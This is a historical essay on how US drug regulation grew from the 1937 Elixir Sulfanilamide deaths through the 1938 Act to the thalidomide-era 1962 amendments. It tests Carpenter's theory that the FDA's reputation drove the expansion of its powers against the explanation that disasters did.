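*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Gisela Sin's study of this period, draws on the papers of Copeland, the FDA, the secretary of agriculture and the American Medical Association, among other sources. In Carpenter's account, as reported in Asterisk, the 1937 deaths at first received limited news coverage because most victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. He says a report that the Agriculture Department helped to write then drew attention to the death of a young white girl, and the resulting sympathy moved Congress.

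The FDA was then part of the Agriculture Department, so the agency's superiors were responsible for the official account of the disaster. Congress had asked for that account. Senator Copeland had sponsored the FDA's bill for four years, and according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group, he quickly brought news of the disaster to Congress, which immediately passed resolutions demanding a full explanation.

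A mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter Joan, who had taken the elixir the first time she needed a doctor. She remembered the child's "little body tossing to and fro" and asked him to stop the sale of such drugs. The girl was probably Joan Marlar, a six-year-old who died in Tulsa on October 5.

Junod found a stranger example in Ruth Lamb's papers. When the bill seemed to be stalling in the Senate, a rumor spread that Hollywood was planning a film about the elixir, perhaps with the child star Shirley Temple as a victim. Lamb, who had sold the film rights to her book for about $2,000, hinted that somebody had invented the rumor to put pressure on Congress. Junod does not vouch for the story, but if it is true, the bill's supporters also thought a dying child would be their most persuasive image.

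Later writers have also made mistakes about who died. Akst reports that 71 adults and 34 children died, so children were about a third of the dead, but Gordon says that the victims were "predominantly children". The error may come from Tulsa, where most of the first known victims were children.

The claim that most victims were African-American men is also doubtful. US Deadly Events' *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, an amateur compilation based largely on Barbara Martin's research, lists victims by place, age and sex. About half the victims listed were men aged 18 or over, so Black men could have been a majority only if practically all of those men were Black. The list does not systematically record race, but one man died at the Afro-American Hospital in Yazoo City, Mississippi, and many of the deaths were in the South, so Black men may still have been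 the largest single group.

The compilation also casts some doubt on the claim that coverage was limited. It cites front-page stories from national news agencies, printed in Biloxi, Mississippi, on October 21 and in Berkeley, California, two days later. Both appeared before Congress met in November and received the department's report, so the report was not the only thing that brought the deaths to national attention. Carpenter may still be right that newspapers gave Black victims less space or sympathy. Testing this would require counting stories and comparing how they described each victim.

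In December 1937 *Time* reprinted a statement that regretted the company's "unfavorable publicity" and offered Samuel Massengill and his employees "a sincere vote of confidence". This supports Carpenter's point that people did not automatically see the deaths as proof that drug companies needed more regulation.

### The clause that Congress enacted

Section 505 of the 1938 Act required a company to file an application before it sent a new drug across state lines. The application had to state the drug's ingredients and composition, describe how the company made it, and include full reports of the company's safety tests, the proposed labels, and, on request, samples. A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognize it as safe for the uses on its label, or if tests had shown it to be safe but patients had not yet used it widely or for long. Drugs already covered by the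 1906 Act were exempt for their existing uses.

The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the secretary of agriculture stopped it. The secretary could extend this period to 180 days from filing if officials needed more time. To refuse a drug, the secretary first had to hold a hearing and then issue an order based on at least one of these findings:

- The company's safety tests were inadequate.
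- The tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing process could not keep the drug up to its standards.
- There was too little information to conclude that the drug was safe.

This reversed the burden of proof that the 1906 Act had placed on officials. They could now keep a drug off the market because its maker had not done enough testing, even if they had no evidence that it was harmful. A company could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the secretary's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them. The secretary could also suspend an application later if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe, or if the company had lied in its application.

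The automatic approval made section 505 weaker than S. 3073. Under Copeland's bill, a company could not sell its new drug until it had the secretary's notice, so a slow or understaffed FDA would have kept drugs off the market by doing nothing. Under the Act, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act in time. Officials had only a limited time to object, though the FDA's official history calls this "pre-market approval". They could object only over safety or manufacturing quality, so a harmless drug that did not work could pass.

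Most of the Act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938. The new-drug clause applied at once.

### What the deaths explain

The timing seems to support the disaster explanation. Campbell, Copeland, Lamb and the women's organizations had campaigned since 1933 with vivid evidence of injuries, but Congress passed their bill only after the elixir deaths, and then within eight months. The officials and their methods had mostly stayed the same, so the deaths are an obvious explanation. Junod concludes that the "emotional horror" pushed the bill through Congress, and Akst quotes Paul Wax, a toxicologist who studied the poisoning and thought it had taken such a disaster to make senators act.

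Cavers gives reasons to be less sure. He wrote that there was seldom any doubt that some new law would pass, and each chamber had approved a version before the deaths. A quarrel over advertising had wrecked the bill in 1936, but Congress removed that obstacle in March 1938, just before the final votes, by giving the subject to the FTC in a separate law. The public also seems to have paid little attention to the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA asking what had happened to it. Charles Jackson's *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* treats the Act as the outcome of a long struggle between interest groups, which fits these details better than a sudden public demand does.

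The deaths probably sped up the law, but nobody can say by how much. They also do not explain why Congress passed the whole bill. On May 5, 1938, the Senate approved S. 3073, a short, separate bill, without debate. Congress could have enacted it in response to the elixir and left cosmetics, food standards and factory inspections for another year.

The origin of the new-drug clause is clearer, and it fits the disaster explanation better than Carpenter's theory, even though his theory should do well on the content of the law. The clause was the most important provision for the FDA's later power, yet it was missing from every bill before the deaths and was a remedy for the harm that had just occurred. Most of the 1938 Act does fit Carpenter's theory, because it consisted of things that officials already wanted. James Hoge, the lawyer for the patent-medicine makers' association, acknowledged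 in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that Campbell had "championed it for years."

A letter from the secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, shows that the department did not treat that provision as the most important part of the bill. Apple growers who disliked the limits on poisonous spray residues had persuaded a House committee to let any of more than 80 federal district courts block the Act's regulations. Wallace replied in 1938 that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to pass S. 5 with this change, even though S. 5 already contained the new-drug clause. He may have expected to get the clause through S. 3073 instead, and the threat may have been a bargaining tactic. It partly worked, since the final Act contained a milder version of the change.

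It is unclear whether Congress chose the FDA to review drugs because of its reputation or because it already regulated them, since the agency had no competitor for the job. The FDA had shown during the recall that it could trace bottles across the country, and it already employed the sort of doctors and chemists the new work needed. The American Medical Association's laboratory had identified the poison first, but Cavers mentions no proposal to give the job to the association or to anybody else.

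The FDA twice lost the contest with the FTC for authority over advertising. The House preferred the FTC in 1936, and Congress confirmed that choice in March 1938, five months after the recall. Cavers thought the FDA was better qualified, and many leading advertisers had come to agree with him. The FTC won because it had more powerful allies in Congress and because many members disliked Tugwell. This is the best evidence from 1938 against a simple version of the reputation theory, since a good technical reputation did not win the FDA authority that a well-connected rival also wanted.

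A defender of Carpenter could answer that an agency can have a strong reputation for one task and not for another. Congress might have trusted the FDA to judge poisons without wanting it to police advertisements. The safeguards in section 505 (a deadline, a hearing and an appeal) suggest that even this trust had limits. But Congress also let officials decide whether a company's tests were "adequate", and over the next two decades the FDA used that word to demand much more than proof that a drug was not poisonous.

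## How drug review grew stricter between 1938 and 1961

The 1938 Act required companies to run "adequate" safety tests on new drugs but did not say which tests would qualify, and FDA officials had no ready answer. In an interview, the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1986), William Goodrich, a lawyer for the agency from 1939 to 1971, doubted that anyone at the time had "a very good idea about what that New Drug Provision was all about." Yet by the mid-1950s officials expected animal studies, detailed patient records and, for some drugs, evidence of benefit. They had raised their demands without another law like the one that followed Elixir Sulfanilamide, so Carpenter's theory should fit this period best.

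### What officials asked companies to prove

Companies filed more than 1,200 applications in the first year, according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Officials at first held formal hearings to refuse the bad ones before the 60-day deadline. Goodrich remembered at most one contested hearing.

Officials later relied more on negotiation. Ralph Smith, the head of the FDA's New Drug Branch, reported in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that 7,365 of 10,350 applications had taken effect by January 1956. About 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn some 500 others, usually after officials objected to the evidence of safety. Another 600 or so were for products that did not need an application, and 100 were pending. Smith gave no figure for formal refusals, which suggests that they were rare. According to an FDA history of clinical trials,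 officials could manage without them because they could delay a drug by requiring more data.

Smith also said that a good application gave each patient's age, sex, illness, dose, length of treatment, laboratory results, harmful effects and "therapeutic results". A drug for arthritis or epilepsy, which people might take for years, needed long animal studies, while shorter ones were enough for an anesthetic. Officials interpreted "new" broadly, so a familiar drug could count as new if its maker changed the coating, the dose or the recommended use. Companies could dispute this in court but generally accepted the FDA's advice.

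Some of these expectations had appeared earlier in a medical journal. *Laboratory and Clinical Appraisal of New Drugs* (Van Winkle, Herwick and colleagues, 1944) said that a new drug should go through several phases of study to reveal both its usefulness and its toxicity. Robert Herwick ran the FDA's drug division, and his coauthor Herbert Calvery had led its pharmacologists. The American Medical Association's drug council issued the paper as its own report. The paper was only advice, but it came partly from the officials who judged the applications. This is an early example of what Carpenter calls conceptual power.

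The FDA's reach grew further because of an accident in about 1941, when a company mixed up tablets of sulfathiazole, an antibacterial drug, with tablets of the sedative phenobarbital. The Act let the FDA take action against an application that contained an untrue statement, so the agency's lawyers argued that the company's description of its factory controls was a continuing promise and that the company had broken it. Goodrich called the case a "real eye-opener" because officials realized that an application could bind a company long after approval. A dangerous mistake thus prompted some of the growth in the FDA's power in these years too, although the new power came from a legal argument and not from Congress.

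### Judging whether a drug worked

The Act told officials to judge safety, but almost every useful drug can do harm. George Larrick, who became commissioner in 1954, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have forced the FDA to take nitroglycerin, sulfanilamide and insulin off the market. Officials therefore decided, he said, that they could not judge the safety of a drug that might save lives without also asking whether it worked (quoted in Seidman, *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation*, 1977).

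Larrick was speaking after Congress had required proof of effectiveness, so he might have exaggerated how much the FDA had done before. But Smith had described similar reasoning in 1956. He wrote that the FDA accepted drugs with a very small margin of safety only if they could save or prolong life and no safer remedy worked. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* adds that if doctors already had an effective treatment for a deadly condition, companies sometimes had to show that their drug for it worked too. Officials reasoned that giving a patient a worthless drug instead of the effective one was unsafe.

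According to an FDA chronology, the law required the agency from 1945 to test and certify all penicillin products for safety and effectiveness, and Congress later extended the rule to all antibiotics.

Seidman points out that for most other drugs, the FDA could not require evidence of effectiveness. The clinical evidence it did receive was often poor. Goodrich called much of it "essentially a bunch of testimonials". A company doctor would hand out samples, and a physician would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had done fine. Smith, by contrast, thought companies were investigating drugs more thoroughly than ever. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Smith was describing his own office and Goodrich had helped draft the law that replaced the old system.

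Later evidence favors Goodrich. When outside experts and the FDA re-examined the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, the FDA concluded that about a third were ineffective. Robert Temple, a later FDA official, said that in those years the agency had "little good evidence of benefit" to weigh against a drug's risks.

### Prescription-only sale

The FDA's early regulations let each manufacturer decide whether to sell a drug by prescription or over the counter with directions for use, so one company sold vitamin C by prescription while others sold it over the counter. In about 1942 Charles Crawford, who had helped write the 1938 Act, devised a stricter rule that would require a prescription for drugs patients could not safely use on their own and adequate directions for all others. The FDA also won a Supreme Court case over sulfathiazole, which soldiers around Columbus, Georgia, had been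 buying to treat their own venereal disease.

Druggists objected most to the FDA's position on refills. Commissioner Paul Dunbar told their trade association that a prescription, like a check, could be used only once. The association's leader swore to get him fired. After much bargaining, the association supported the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951, which wrote the FDA's distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into law and let doctors authorize refills by telephone.

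Congress thus confirmed a rule that officials had already made, without a disaster prompting it to act. This supports Carpenter's argument, although the druggists, who had stores in every congressional district, may have influenced the vote more than the FDA's reputation did.

### A small staff

The scientists in charge of drug review had strong credentials. Theodore Klumpp had taught at Yale, and Smith had chaired the pharmacology department at Tulane University's medical school. But their agency had little money. Congress cut the FDA's budget in the late 1940s. According to Goodrich, this was mainly because a committee chairman resented the FDA's ruling that some cut-up beets were not "young beets". In 1955 the agency's entire budget was still only about $5 million a year.

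Crawford, by then commissioner, looked for outside support. According to the FDA's *Charles Crawford*, he suggested in 1953 that an advisory committee examine the agency's resources. The committee, which included industry leaders and was chaired by a General Mills executive, reported in 1955 that the FDA had "insufficient funds, staff, and facilities" and needed at least three times as many staff. The FDA credits the findings with several years of growth. This was skillful bureaucratic entrepreneurship, but the industry members had their own reasons to help, since many of the committee's proposals on drugs were meant to speed up reviews.

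The medical division became the Bureau of Medicine in 1957, but Truthout's *If Frances Kelsey Could Protect America From the Pharmaceutical Industry in 1962* reports that only seven full-time physicians were reviewing drug applications in 1960. Time's *Medicine* put the 1956 workload at 600 new approvals and 4,000 to 5,000 modifications. At that rate, seven physicians would each have handled about 85 approvals and 600 modifications a year, though pharmacologists and chemists shared the work.

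The FDA stopped reviewing some drugs even as it reviewed others more strictly. Goodrich recalled that as money grew tighter, reviewers ruled more often that a product was no longer a new drug. Its maker then no longer had to report changes, and competitors could sell copies that the FDA had never reviewed.

### Drugs already on sale

The FDA had much less control once it had let a drug onto the market. Smith acknowledged that ordinary use was usually "a more severe test" of safety than supervised studies. The FDA could suspend a drug that proved too dangerous, and sometimes did, but nobody had to report injuries to it. After the antibiotic chloramphenicol caused fatal blood disorders in the early 1950s, the agency began a pilot program in 1955 to collect voluntary reports from hospitals and pharmacists. According to the FDA, reports were normally scarce.

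*Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) found that officials repeatedly tried to restrict tranquilizers, sedatives and stimulants from the 1940s through the 1980s, and largely failed. Around mid-century, between a sixth and a quarter of Americans used these drugs each year. Nachlis argues that the FDA put its effort into approval partly because letting a deadly drug through would damage its reputation. So a concern for reputation can also leave an agency weak in areas that attract less blame.

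The FDA also had little control over what companies did before they submitted an application. According to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, the 1938 Act did not require companies to tell the agency that they were testing a drug on people.

### Did reputation cause the growth?

These years matter to Carpenter's theory because the FDA demanded more while the law on new drugs barely changed, which the disaster explanation does little to account for. The FDA also appears to have been well regarded before thalidomide made it famous. In 1956 Time wrote that reputable manufacturers were "deeply grateful" to the FDA, and that industry had strongly resisted attempts to give the agency's top job to political appointees. But Carpenter himself was cautious about the period, and in his 2007 outline he titled the chapter on 1947 to 1961 "The Ambiguous Emergence of U.S. Pharmaceutical Regulation".

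Advances in pharmacology would have made applications longer under any regulator. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for an epinephrine product in 1938, 73 for a cough medicine in 1948, 430 for another drug in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. The company had probably done much of the work for the last application before Congress passed the 1962 amendments that October, although Seidman presents its length as an effect of them. The products also differed greatly, since healthy women might take a contraceptive for years. Scientists outside the FDA were raising their standards too. The psychiatrist David Healy quotes the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna, who considered it "an accepted fact" that nobody could judge a drug's toxicity and efficacy separately.

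Some companies wanted official approval for their drugs. The University of Toronto had controlled the quality of insulin through its patents, and when these were about to expire in 1941, the manufacturers supported a law that required the FDA to test every batch. The 600 unnecessary applications that Smith counted may also have come from firms that wanted the FDA's approval, or from firms that were being careful. The explanation that companies wanted approval overlaps with Carpenter's, because approval is worth more if buyers trust the agency that grants it.

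The strongest alternative to reputation as an explanation is ordinary legal discretion. Congress had let officials decide whether a company's tests were adequate, so they could ask for more each year without a new law. This explanation is supported by the fact that the FDA had the same reputation with the same companies before and after approval, but far more influence while it could still keep the drug off the market. Reputation may help explain why companies so rarely went to court, but a company waiting to sell a drug also had good reason not to spend months suing the FDA. The veto was probably the main reason review grew stricter, and the FDA's scientific standing made its demands easier to accept.

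### The Welch scandal

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry, at first mainly about high prices. In May and June 1960, his Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly investigated Henry Welch, director of the FDA's Antibiotics Division, for conflicts of interest, and published the record in *Administered Prices* (1960).

Welch earned $17,500 a year from the government. Time reported that he also made $260,766 from ventures that depended on the companies he regulated. Most of it, $173,293, was his share of the income from reprints of articles in medical journals he edited. Drug companies bought the reprints to promote their products to doctors. He made another $36,750 from a company that published the papers of conferences his own division helped to sponsor. According to Goodrich, Welch had a heart attack, did not testify and retired around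 that time.

Companies also paid fees to have their antibiotics tested, and these fees funded Welch's division. Congress gave the FDA so little money that some of the fees covered its other expenses, and Goodrich said Welch saw himself as the agency's "financial benefactor". The scandal was especially damaging because antibiotics were the main group of drugs that the FDA already had to certify as effective.

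Some of the agency's drug reviewers had also gone to work for industry. Herwick joined American Home Products, and Klumpp became president of the drug company Winthrop-Stearns. By June 1962 Klumpp was on the board of the manufacturers' association, and the Cry Wolf Project quotes him telling a House committee that the "FDA should not be the arbiter" when scientists disagreed about whether a drug worked.

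The scandal is a problem for Carpenter's argument because it hurt the FDA's moral reputation in Congress only two years before Congress greatly increased the agency's power. He could reply that the New Drug Branch had a better reputation than Welch's division, or that the FDA had regained trust by 1962. But if it regained that trust through Kelsey's stand against thalidomide, the disaster again explains much of the increase in power.

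### How much of the 1962 settlement was already practice?

| Required from 1962 | FDA practice by 1961 |
|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | Required for antibiotics; considered for some drugs against deadly diseases; not required for most others |
| Well-controlled clinical trials | Officials asked for detailed patient records but often received testimonials |
| Explicit FDA approval before sale | Applications took effect automatically, but officials could delay them by asking for more data |
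| FDA monitoring of human trials, usually with patients' consent | No requirement |
| Company reports of harm from drugs on sale | Voluntary reports, mostly from hospitals |
| FDA control of prescription drug advertising | From about 1960, promotional labeling had to match the official brochure; the FTC controlled advertisements |

The change to explicit approval mostly confirmed existing practice, since few companies could get a drug past a determined reviewer even under the old law. The effectiveness rule also built on existing practice, but officials had judged effectiveness for only some drugs, often on weak evidence. The rules on human trials and the duty to report harm were almost entirely new. FDA officials knew they lacked a general power to demand proof of effectiveness, and Goodrich said they had asked Congress for it before Kefauver's hearings.

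## Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In October 1962 Congress gave the FDA a general power to demand proof that drugs work. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 babies by then, but it never went on sale in the United States, and the bill that became the 1962 amendments began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Carpenter's explanation of how the drug and the bill became connected depends heavily on a newspaper story from July 1962.

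### Kelsey's review

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, which the German firm Chemie Grünenthal had developed. Doctors abroad prescribed it for anxiety, sleeplessness and morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer, who had the usual 60 days to object.

Kelsey found the evidence thin. The file contained mostly anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company employed. Merrell's rat studies seemed to show a wide margin of safety, but nobody had tested whether rats absorbed the drug. These details come from a pharmacist's tribute to Kelsey. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who are otherwise hostile to her, quote it in a winter 2024–2025 article for the libertarian Cato Institute.

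Frances Kelsey kept Merrell's thalidomide application from taking effect, without refusing it, by declaring it incomplete and asking for more data. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness in their feet and hands after long use of thalidomide. She asked Merrell about nerve damage and then for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. According to the FDA, the company put increasing pressure on her, and she told a reporter that people had hinted she was unreasonable and even stupid.

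Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in babies. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. By the time most Americans heard of Kelsey, the drug had been off the German and British markets for about eight months, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

### A bill about prices

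Senator Estes Kefauver introduced his drug bill, S. 1552, in April 1961, after 16 months of hearings. He wanted to make drugs cheaper, chiefly by forcing companies to share their patents. Under the version he was still defending in August 1962, a qualified competitor could license a patent after three years, for an 8 percent royalty, if the patent holder charged druggists more than five times what the drug had cost to develop and make. The bill also required drug factories to have a federal license and new drugs to be proven effective.

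Kefauver described the bill's supporters and opponents to the Senate on August 23, 1962, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1962). Drug manufacturers had at first opposed all of his proposals but later accepted about three-quarters of them. The American Medical Association's witnesses supported none of them, but the New England Journal of Medicine ran six editorials in favor of most of the bill. Kefauver's subcommittee approved a revised version in March 1962 by five votes to three, along party lines. On April 10 President John F. Kennedy wrote to James Eastland, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, to ask for early passage. Kennedy endorsed the effectiveness rule and was willing to let the patent-licensing clause wait.

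The bill then stalled in Eastland's committee. Wilbur Cohen, who managed legislation for the FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, explained why in an interview with the historian Richard McFadyen (*Wilbur J. Cohen*, National Library of Medicine, 1974). Cohen had concluded that Kefauver did not have the votes. He and a White House aide went to see Eastland, who offered to accept whatever Cohen could agree on with a group of men in the next room. The two who mattered were Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug industry, and the counsel to the committee's Republicans.

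Kefauver learned of the June 8 meeting only when Senator Everett Dirksen proposed 12 amendments in committee that would weaken the bill, and he denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Later that month the department's secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, told a House committee that he did not support the amendments after all. Cohen could not remember why the department had changed its position, but he defended the original bargain, saying that Kefauver and his staff would not compromise and that every law came out of meetings like that one.

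The timing doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that the thalidomide disaster produced the amendments. American newspapers had reported widely on the babies harmed by the drug since April 1962, but two months later officials and senators were weakening the drug bill.

### The leak

On July 15 the Washington Post published an article by Morton Mintz about the FDA doctor who had kept thalidomide off the market. Carpenter calls the article "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation." According to Asterisk's summary of his account, Kefauver's subcommittee gave Mintz the story and the FDA confirmed it.

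Mintz's recollections support this. In Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*, he wrote that the tip came from an aide to Kefauver, whose opponents had "gutted" the bill a few weeks earlier. He told Nieman Watchdog that a Post colleague, Bernard Nossiter, had passed it on. The aide had an obvious motive, and Cohen's interview suggests that the subcommittee's staff had leaked information to the press before. In early 1962, information from talks about a presidential message on consumer protection reached the columnist Drew Pearson. Kennedy decided that John Blair, the subcommittee's economist, must have leaked it, and barred him from the White House.

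There is less evidence that the subcommittee controlled the timing. Mintz recalled in a video interview that an editor had held the tip until the paper's medical reporter, who might not have been indignant enough, went on vacation. The Post therefore chose the day of publication, though the aide may have chosen the summer. The leak also came from the Senate, whereas Carpenter's theory is mainly about what agencies do for themselves. On this evidence, the FDA's contribution was employing Kelsey and confirming the facts.

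On August 1 a Senate subcommittee under Hubert Humphrey learned that Merrell had given American doctors 2.5 million thalidomide pills, which it called experimental. According to the FDA, the company had supplied 1,200 physicians, including some who treated pregnant women, without the agency's knowledge. The FDA began a national search for the remaining pills, and Kennedy warned Americans to check their medicine cabinets. Mintz wrote that Merrell's pills had harmed 10 American babies. The FDA counts 17 American cases in all, perhaps because it includes babies whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

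That month Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for distinguished civilian service. On August 3 he sent Eastland seven amendments to strengthen the bill and protect Americans from "unsafe and worthless drug products" (Kennedy 1962, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Hooper and Henderson claim that the president had opposed the bill until a few weeks earlier. His April letter contradicts that claim, although his officials had helped to weaken the bill in June. Thalidomide made him willing to fight for a stronger bill.

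Eastland's committee unanimously adopted a stronger version on August 20. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress* records that the House approved the final text on October 4 by 347 votes to 0. Kennedy signed it six days later.

### The bill before and after

The committee had sent its weaker bill to the full Senate on July 19, four days after Mintz's article but before Congress had responded to it. Over the following month the committee changed the bill, and Eastland and Kefauver explained many of these changes in speeches on August 23. The table compares the bill before August with the law that Kennedy signed, the US Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962).

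| Subject | Before August 1962 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | In Kefauver's bill from 1961; Kennedy endorsed it in April | "Substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies by qualified experts |
| Approval before sale | Not among Kennedy's requests in April | No sale without the FDA's approval; it has 180 days to approve a drug or offer a hearing |
| Emergency removal | Not among Kennedy's requests in April | The secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard" |
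| Tests on people | Companies keep records and report results | The FDA can also require animal tests first; doctors must usually get patients' consent |
| Reports of harm from drugs on sale | In the bill; Kennedy had asked for it in April | Kept |
| Factory standards | In the bill, but weaker | A drug is illegal if its maker does not follow "current good manufacturing practice" |
| Factory licenses | Kefauver's proposal; the committee preferred registration and inspection | Registration and inspection |
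| Generic names on labels | Kefauver wanted them as large as the brand name | At least half as large |
| Lower prices through patent licensing | The committee had already removed it | Nothing |

Some of the August changes clearly responded to thalidomide. Kefauver explained the emergency power by asking senators to imagine that thalidomide had reached the American market and that the FDA had then learned of the deformed babies. He also announced an amendment on animal testing, because he believed tests on rabbits would have revealed the danger. The FDA says it drafted provisions specifically to prevent a similar disaster.

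Other provisions of the 1962 amendments had little to do with thalidomide. Cohen spent days on the rule about good manufacturing practice, after long talks with the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick. He had read the history of the 1938 Act, reasoned that the next disaster would not involve thalidomide, and asked himself what could still make a difference in 10, 20 or 30 years.

Despite public anger, Congress left patent licensing, the part of the bill Kefauver had cared about most, out of the law. He had tried again on August 23 to restore it. He also told the Senate that the bill was still weaker in most respects than the one he had introduced in 1961. In response to the disaster, Congress restored some of what lobbying had removed and added rules on human testing, but it did not go far beyond what Kefauver had wanted before anyone knew about the birth defects.

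### Why a dangerous drug led to a rule about effectiveness

Thalidomide calmed people and helped them sleep, and doctors still prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for skin conditions caused by leprosy. Merrell could probably have proved that thalidomide was an effective sedative if required to. The danger was to unborn children, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. Hooper and Henderson conclude that Kefauver's bill "had almost nothing to do with the thalidomide tragedy." Their conclusion leaves out the new rules on human testing, but it is a fair criticism of the effectiveness requirement.

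Supporters of the effectiveness requirement also had arguments that did not depend on thalidomide. FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) gives the agency's reasoning that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, which officials had already applied to some drugs before 1962. Ribicoff pointed out that makers of hog medicines had been required since 1913 to show that their products worked, while makers of human medicines had not.

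Cohen thought that after the disaster Congress would have passed almost anything, even a bill "saying 'We're against thalidomide.'" In his view, the earlier negotiations determined what kind of law it passed. Congress required proof of effectiveness because a bill that required it already existed.

Participants disagreed about who had originated the effectiveness rule. Kefauver told the Senate that his bill "was not one recommended by the Food and Drug Administration", although its officials later endorsed most of the provisions. But Theodore Ellenbogen, the department's lawyer for drug legislation, said in the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the department had been planning the rule, and wider testing of antibiotics, long before Kefauver's bill. He said Kefauver adopted these ideas after Larrick and the secretary of the time mentioned them at his hearings.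 Ellenbogen credited Kefauver with the rules on generic names and the proposal to license factories.

Each man had reason to claim the credit. McFadyen, who also interviewed Ellenbogen, suspected that Kefauver's investigation had pushed the department into action, because the department's draft bill dated from 1960 and the hearings had begun in December 1959. Ellenbogen called this a coincidence, but he was unsure of the draft's date and later rewrote much of the transcript. However, Goodrich recalled an earlier request to Congress, which supports Ellenbogen's account. A department draft from before December 1959 would settle the question.

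The effectiveness rule was in a Senate bill by April 1961, at least six months before doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects. The most important clause of the 1938 law, by contrast, appeared only after the sulfanilamide deaths. Carpenter's theory of where a law's content comes from therefore fits the 1962 amendments much better than the 1938 law, though part of the credit may belong to a senator rather than the agency.

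### Did Kelsey deserve her reputation?

Hooper and Henderson think the FDA received credit for an accident. They point out that the agency never rejected thalidomide and learned about the birth defects when the public did. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote in 2007 that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug out. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the problem, and a clinical trial of normal size might have missed it.

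The article also repeats a story from Solomon Steiner, who says he worked with Kelsey at the drug company Lederle after her FDA career. According to Steiner, she had lost part of Merrell's file and kept asking for more information partly to hide the loss. The article offers no document to support the story. Kelsey stayed at the FDA until 2005, when she was 90, so it is hard to see when she could have worked at Lederle afterwards.

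One account gets the main facts right but understates what Kelsey did. It says thalidomide was late "simply because she was awaiting additional information", as if this were an excuse. She was holding Merrell to the burden of proof in the 1938 Act. If she had done nothing, thalidomide could have gone on sale in November 1960, about a year before the news from Germany. She also had reason to be suspicious, since she had already asked about nerve damage and pregnancy. She was lucky in the timing, because if the German doctors had needed another two years to discover the harm, Merrell might have answered all her questions and won approval.

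The 2.5 million pills are a more serious problem for the FDA's reputation. The agency had stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide but not from giving it away, and it did not know how many doctors had the drug. A less friendly reporter could have written that the regulator had lost track of a dangerous drug.

Other parts of the FDA's record were weak. Kefauver's committee had published a list of drugs that the agency had let onto the market and later had to remove, some after deaths. In 1960 the FDA approved Enovid, the first contraceptive pill, although only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more. According to Mintz, a Senate subcommittee published this figure in early 1963, and almost nobody noticed. His article on Kelsey prompted a series of FDA employees to complain to him that their superiors were rushing drugs through.

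Carpenter can reply that an agency's reputation depends on what audiences believe, and that they judge the agency by the conduct they can see. He told the Harvard Gazette that the public trusts the FDA because people believe it "has kept them safe." In the summer of 1962, people could see that a government doctor had refused to give in to a drug company, and few of them had read the evidence on Enovid. The Post had not deceived its readers about Kelsey. Mintz wrote that her story was not one of "inspired prophesies" or research breakthroughs, and that what she did was "refuse to be hurried", so Hooper and Henderson are partly criticizing a legend that developed later.

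This reply explains how the FDA could gain so much from one case, but it does not show that the agency was widely trusted before the story broke. Kelsey became famous for using a veto that Congress had given the FDA after the elixir deaths. In this case, the agency's existing power produced its reputation, which then helped it gain more power.

Regulators also learned from the episode which kind of mistake to fear. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, argued in Issues in Science and Technology that approving a harmful drug can end a reviewer's career, while delaying a useful one attracts little attention. Hooper and Henderson think such delays were widespread after 1962. They cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen 61 percent below what he would have expected without the law. They conclude that the law caused more deaths than thalidomide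 did. Even if they are right, their argument is about whether the law was wise, not how it came about. But it suggests that a regulator can build a reputation for protecting people partly because the patients it harms are hard to identify.

### The four questions in 1962

The disaster explanation best explains the timing of the law. In October 1962, Time reported that the "national shock" over thalidomide, rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation, had got the law passed. McFadyen thought that without the shock there would probably have been no law. That may go too far, since the Judiciary Committee was ready to send a weaker bill to the Senate anyway. Congress had also known about the birth defects since April, but acted only after newspapers and hearings had given the story an American heroine and then American victims. Carpenter is right that somebody had to turn the event into a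 reason for legislation, but a senator's aide started that effort.

The evidence on the content of the amendments mostly favors Carpenter. The effectiveness rule, the requirement to report harm and the factory standards all came from proposals made before the thalidomide scandal. The exceptions are the emergency power and the rules on animal tests and patients' consent, which were responses to the scandal.

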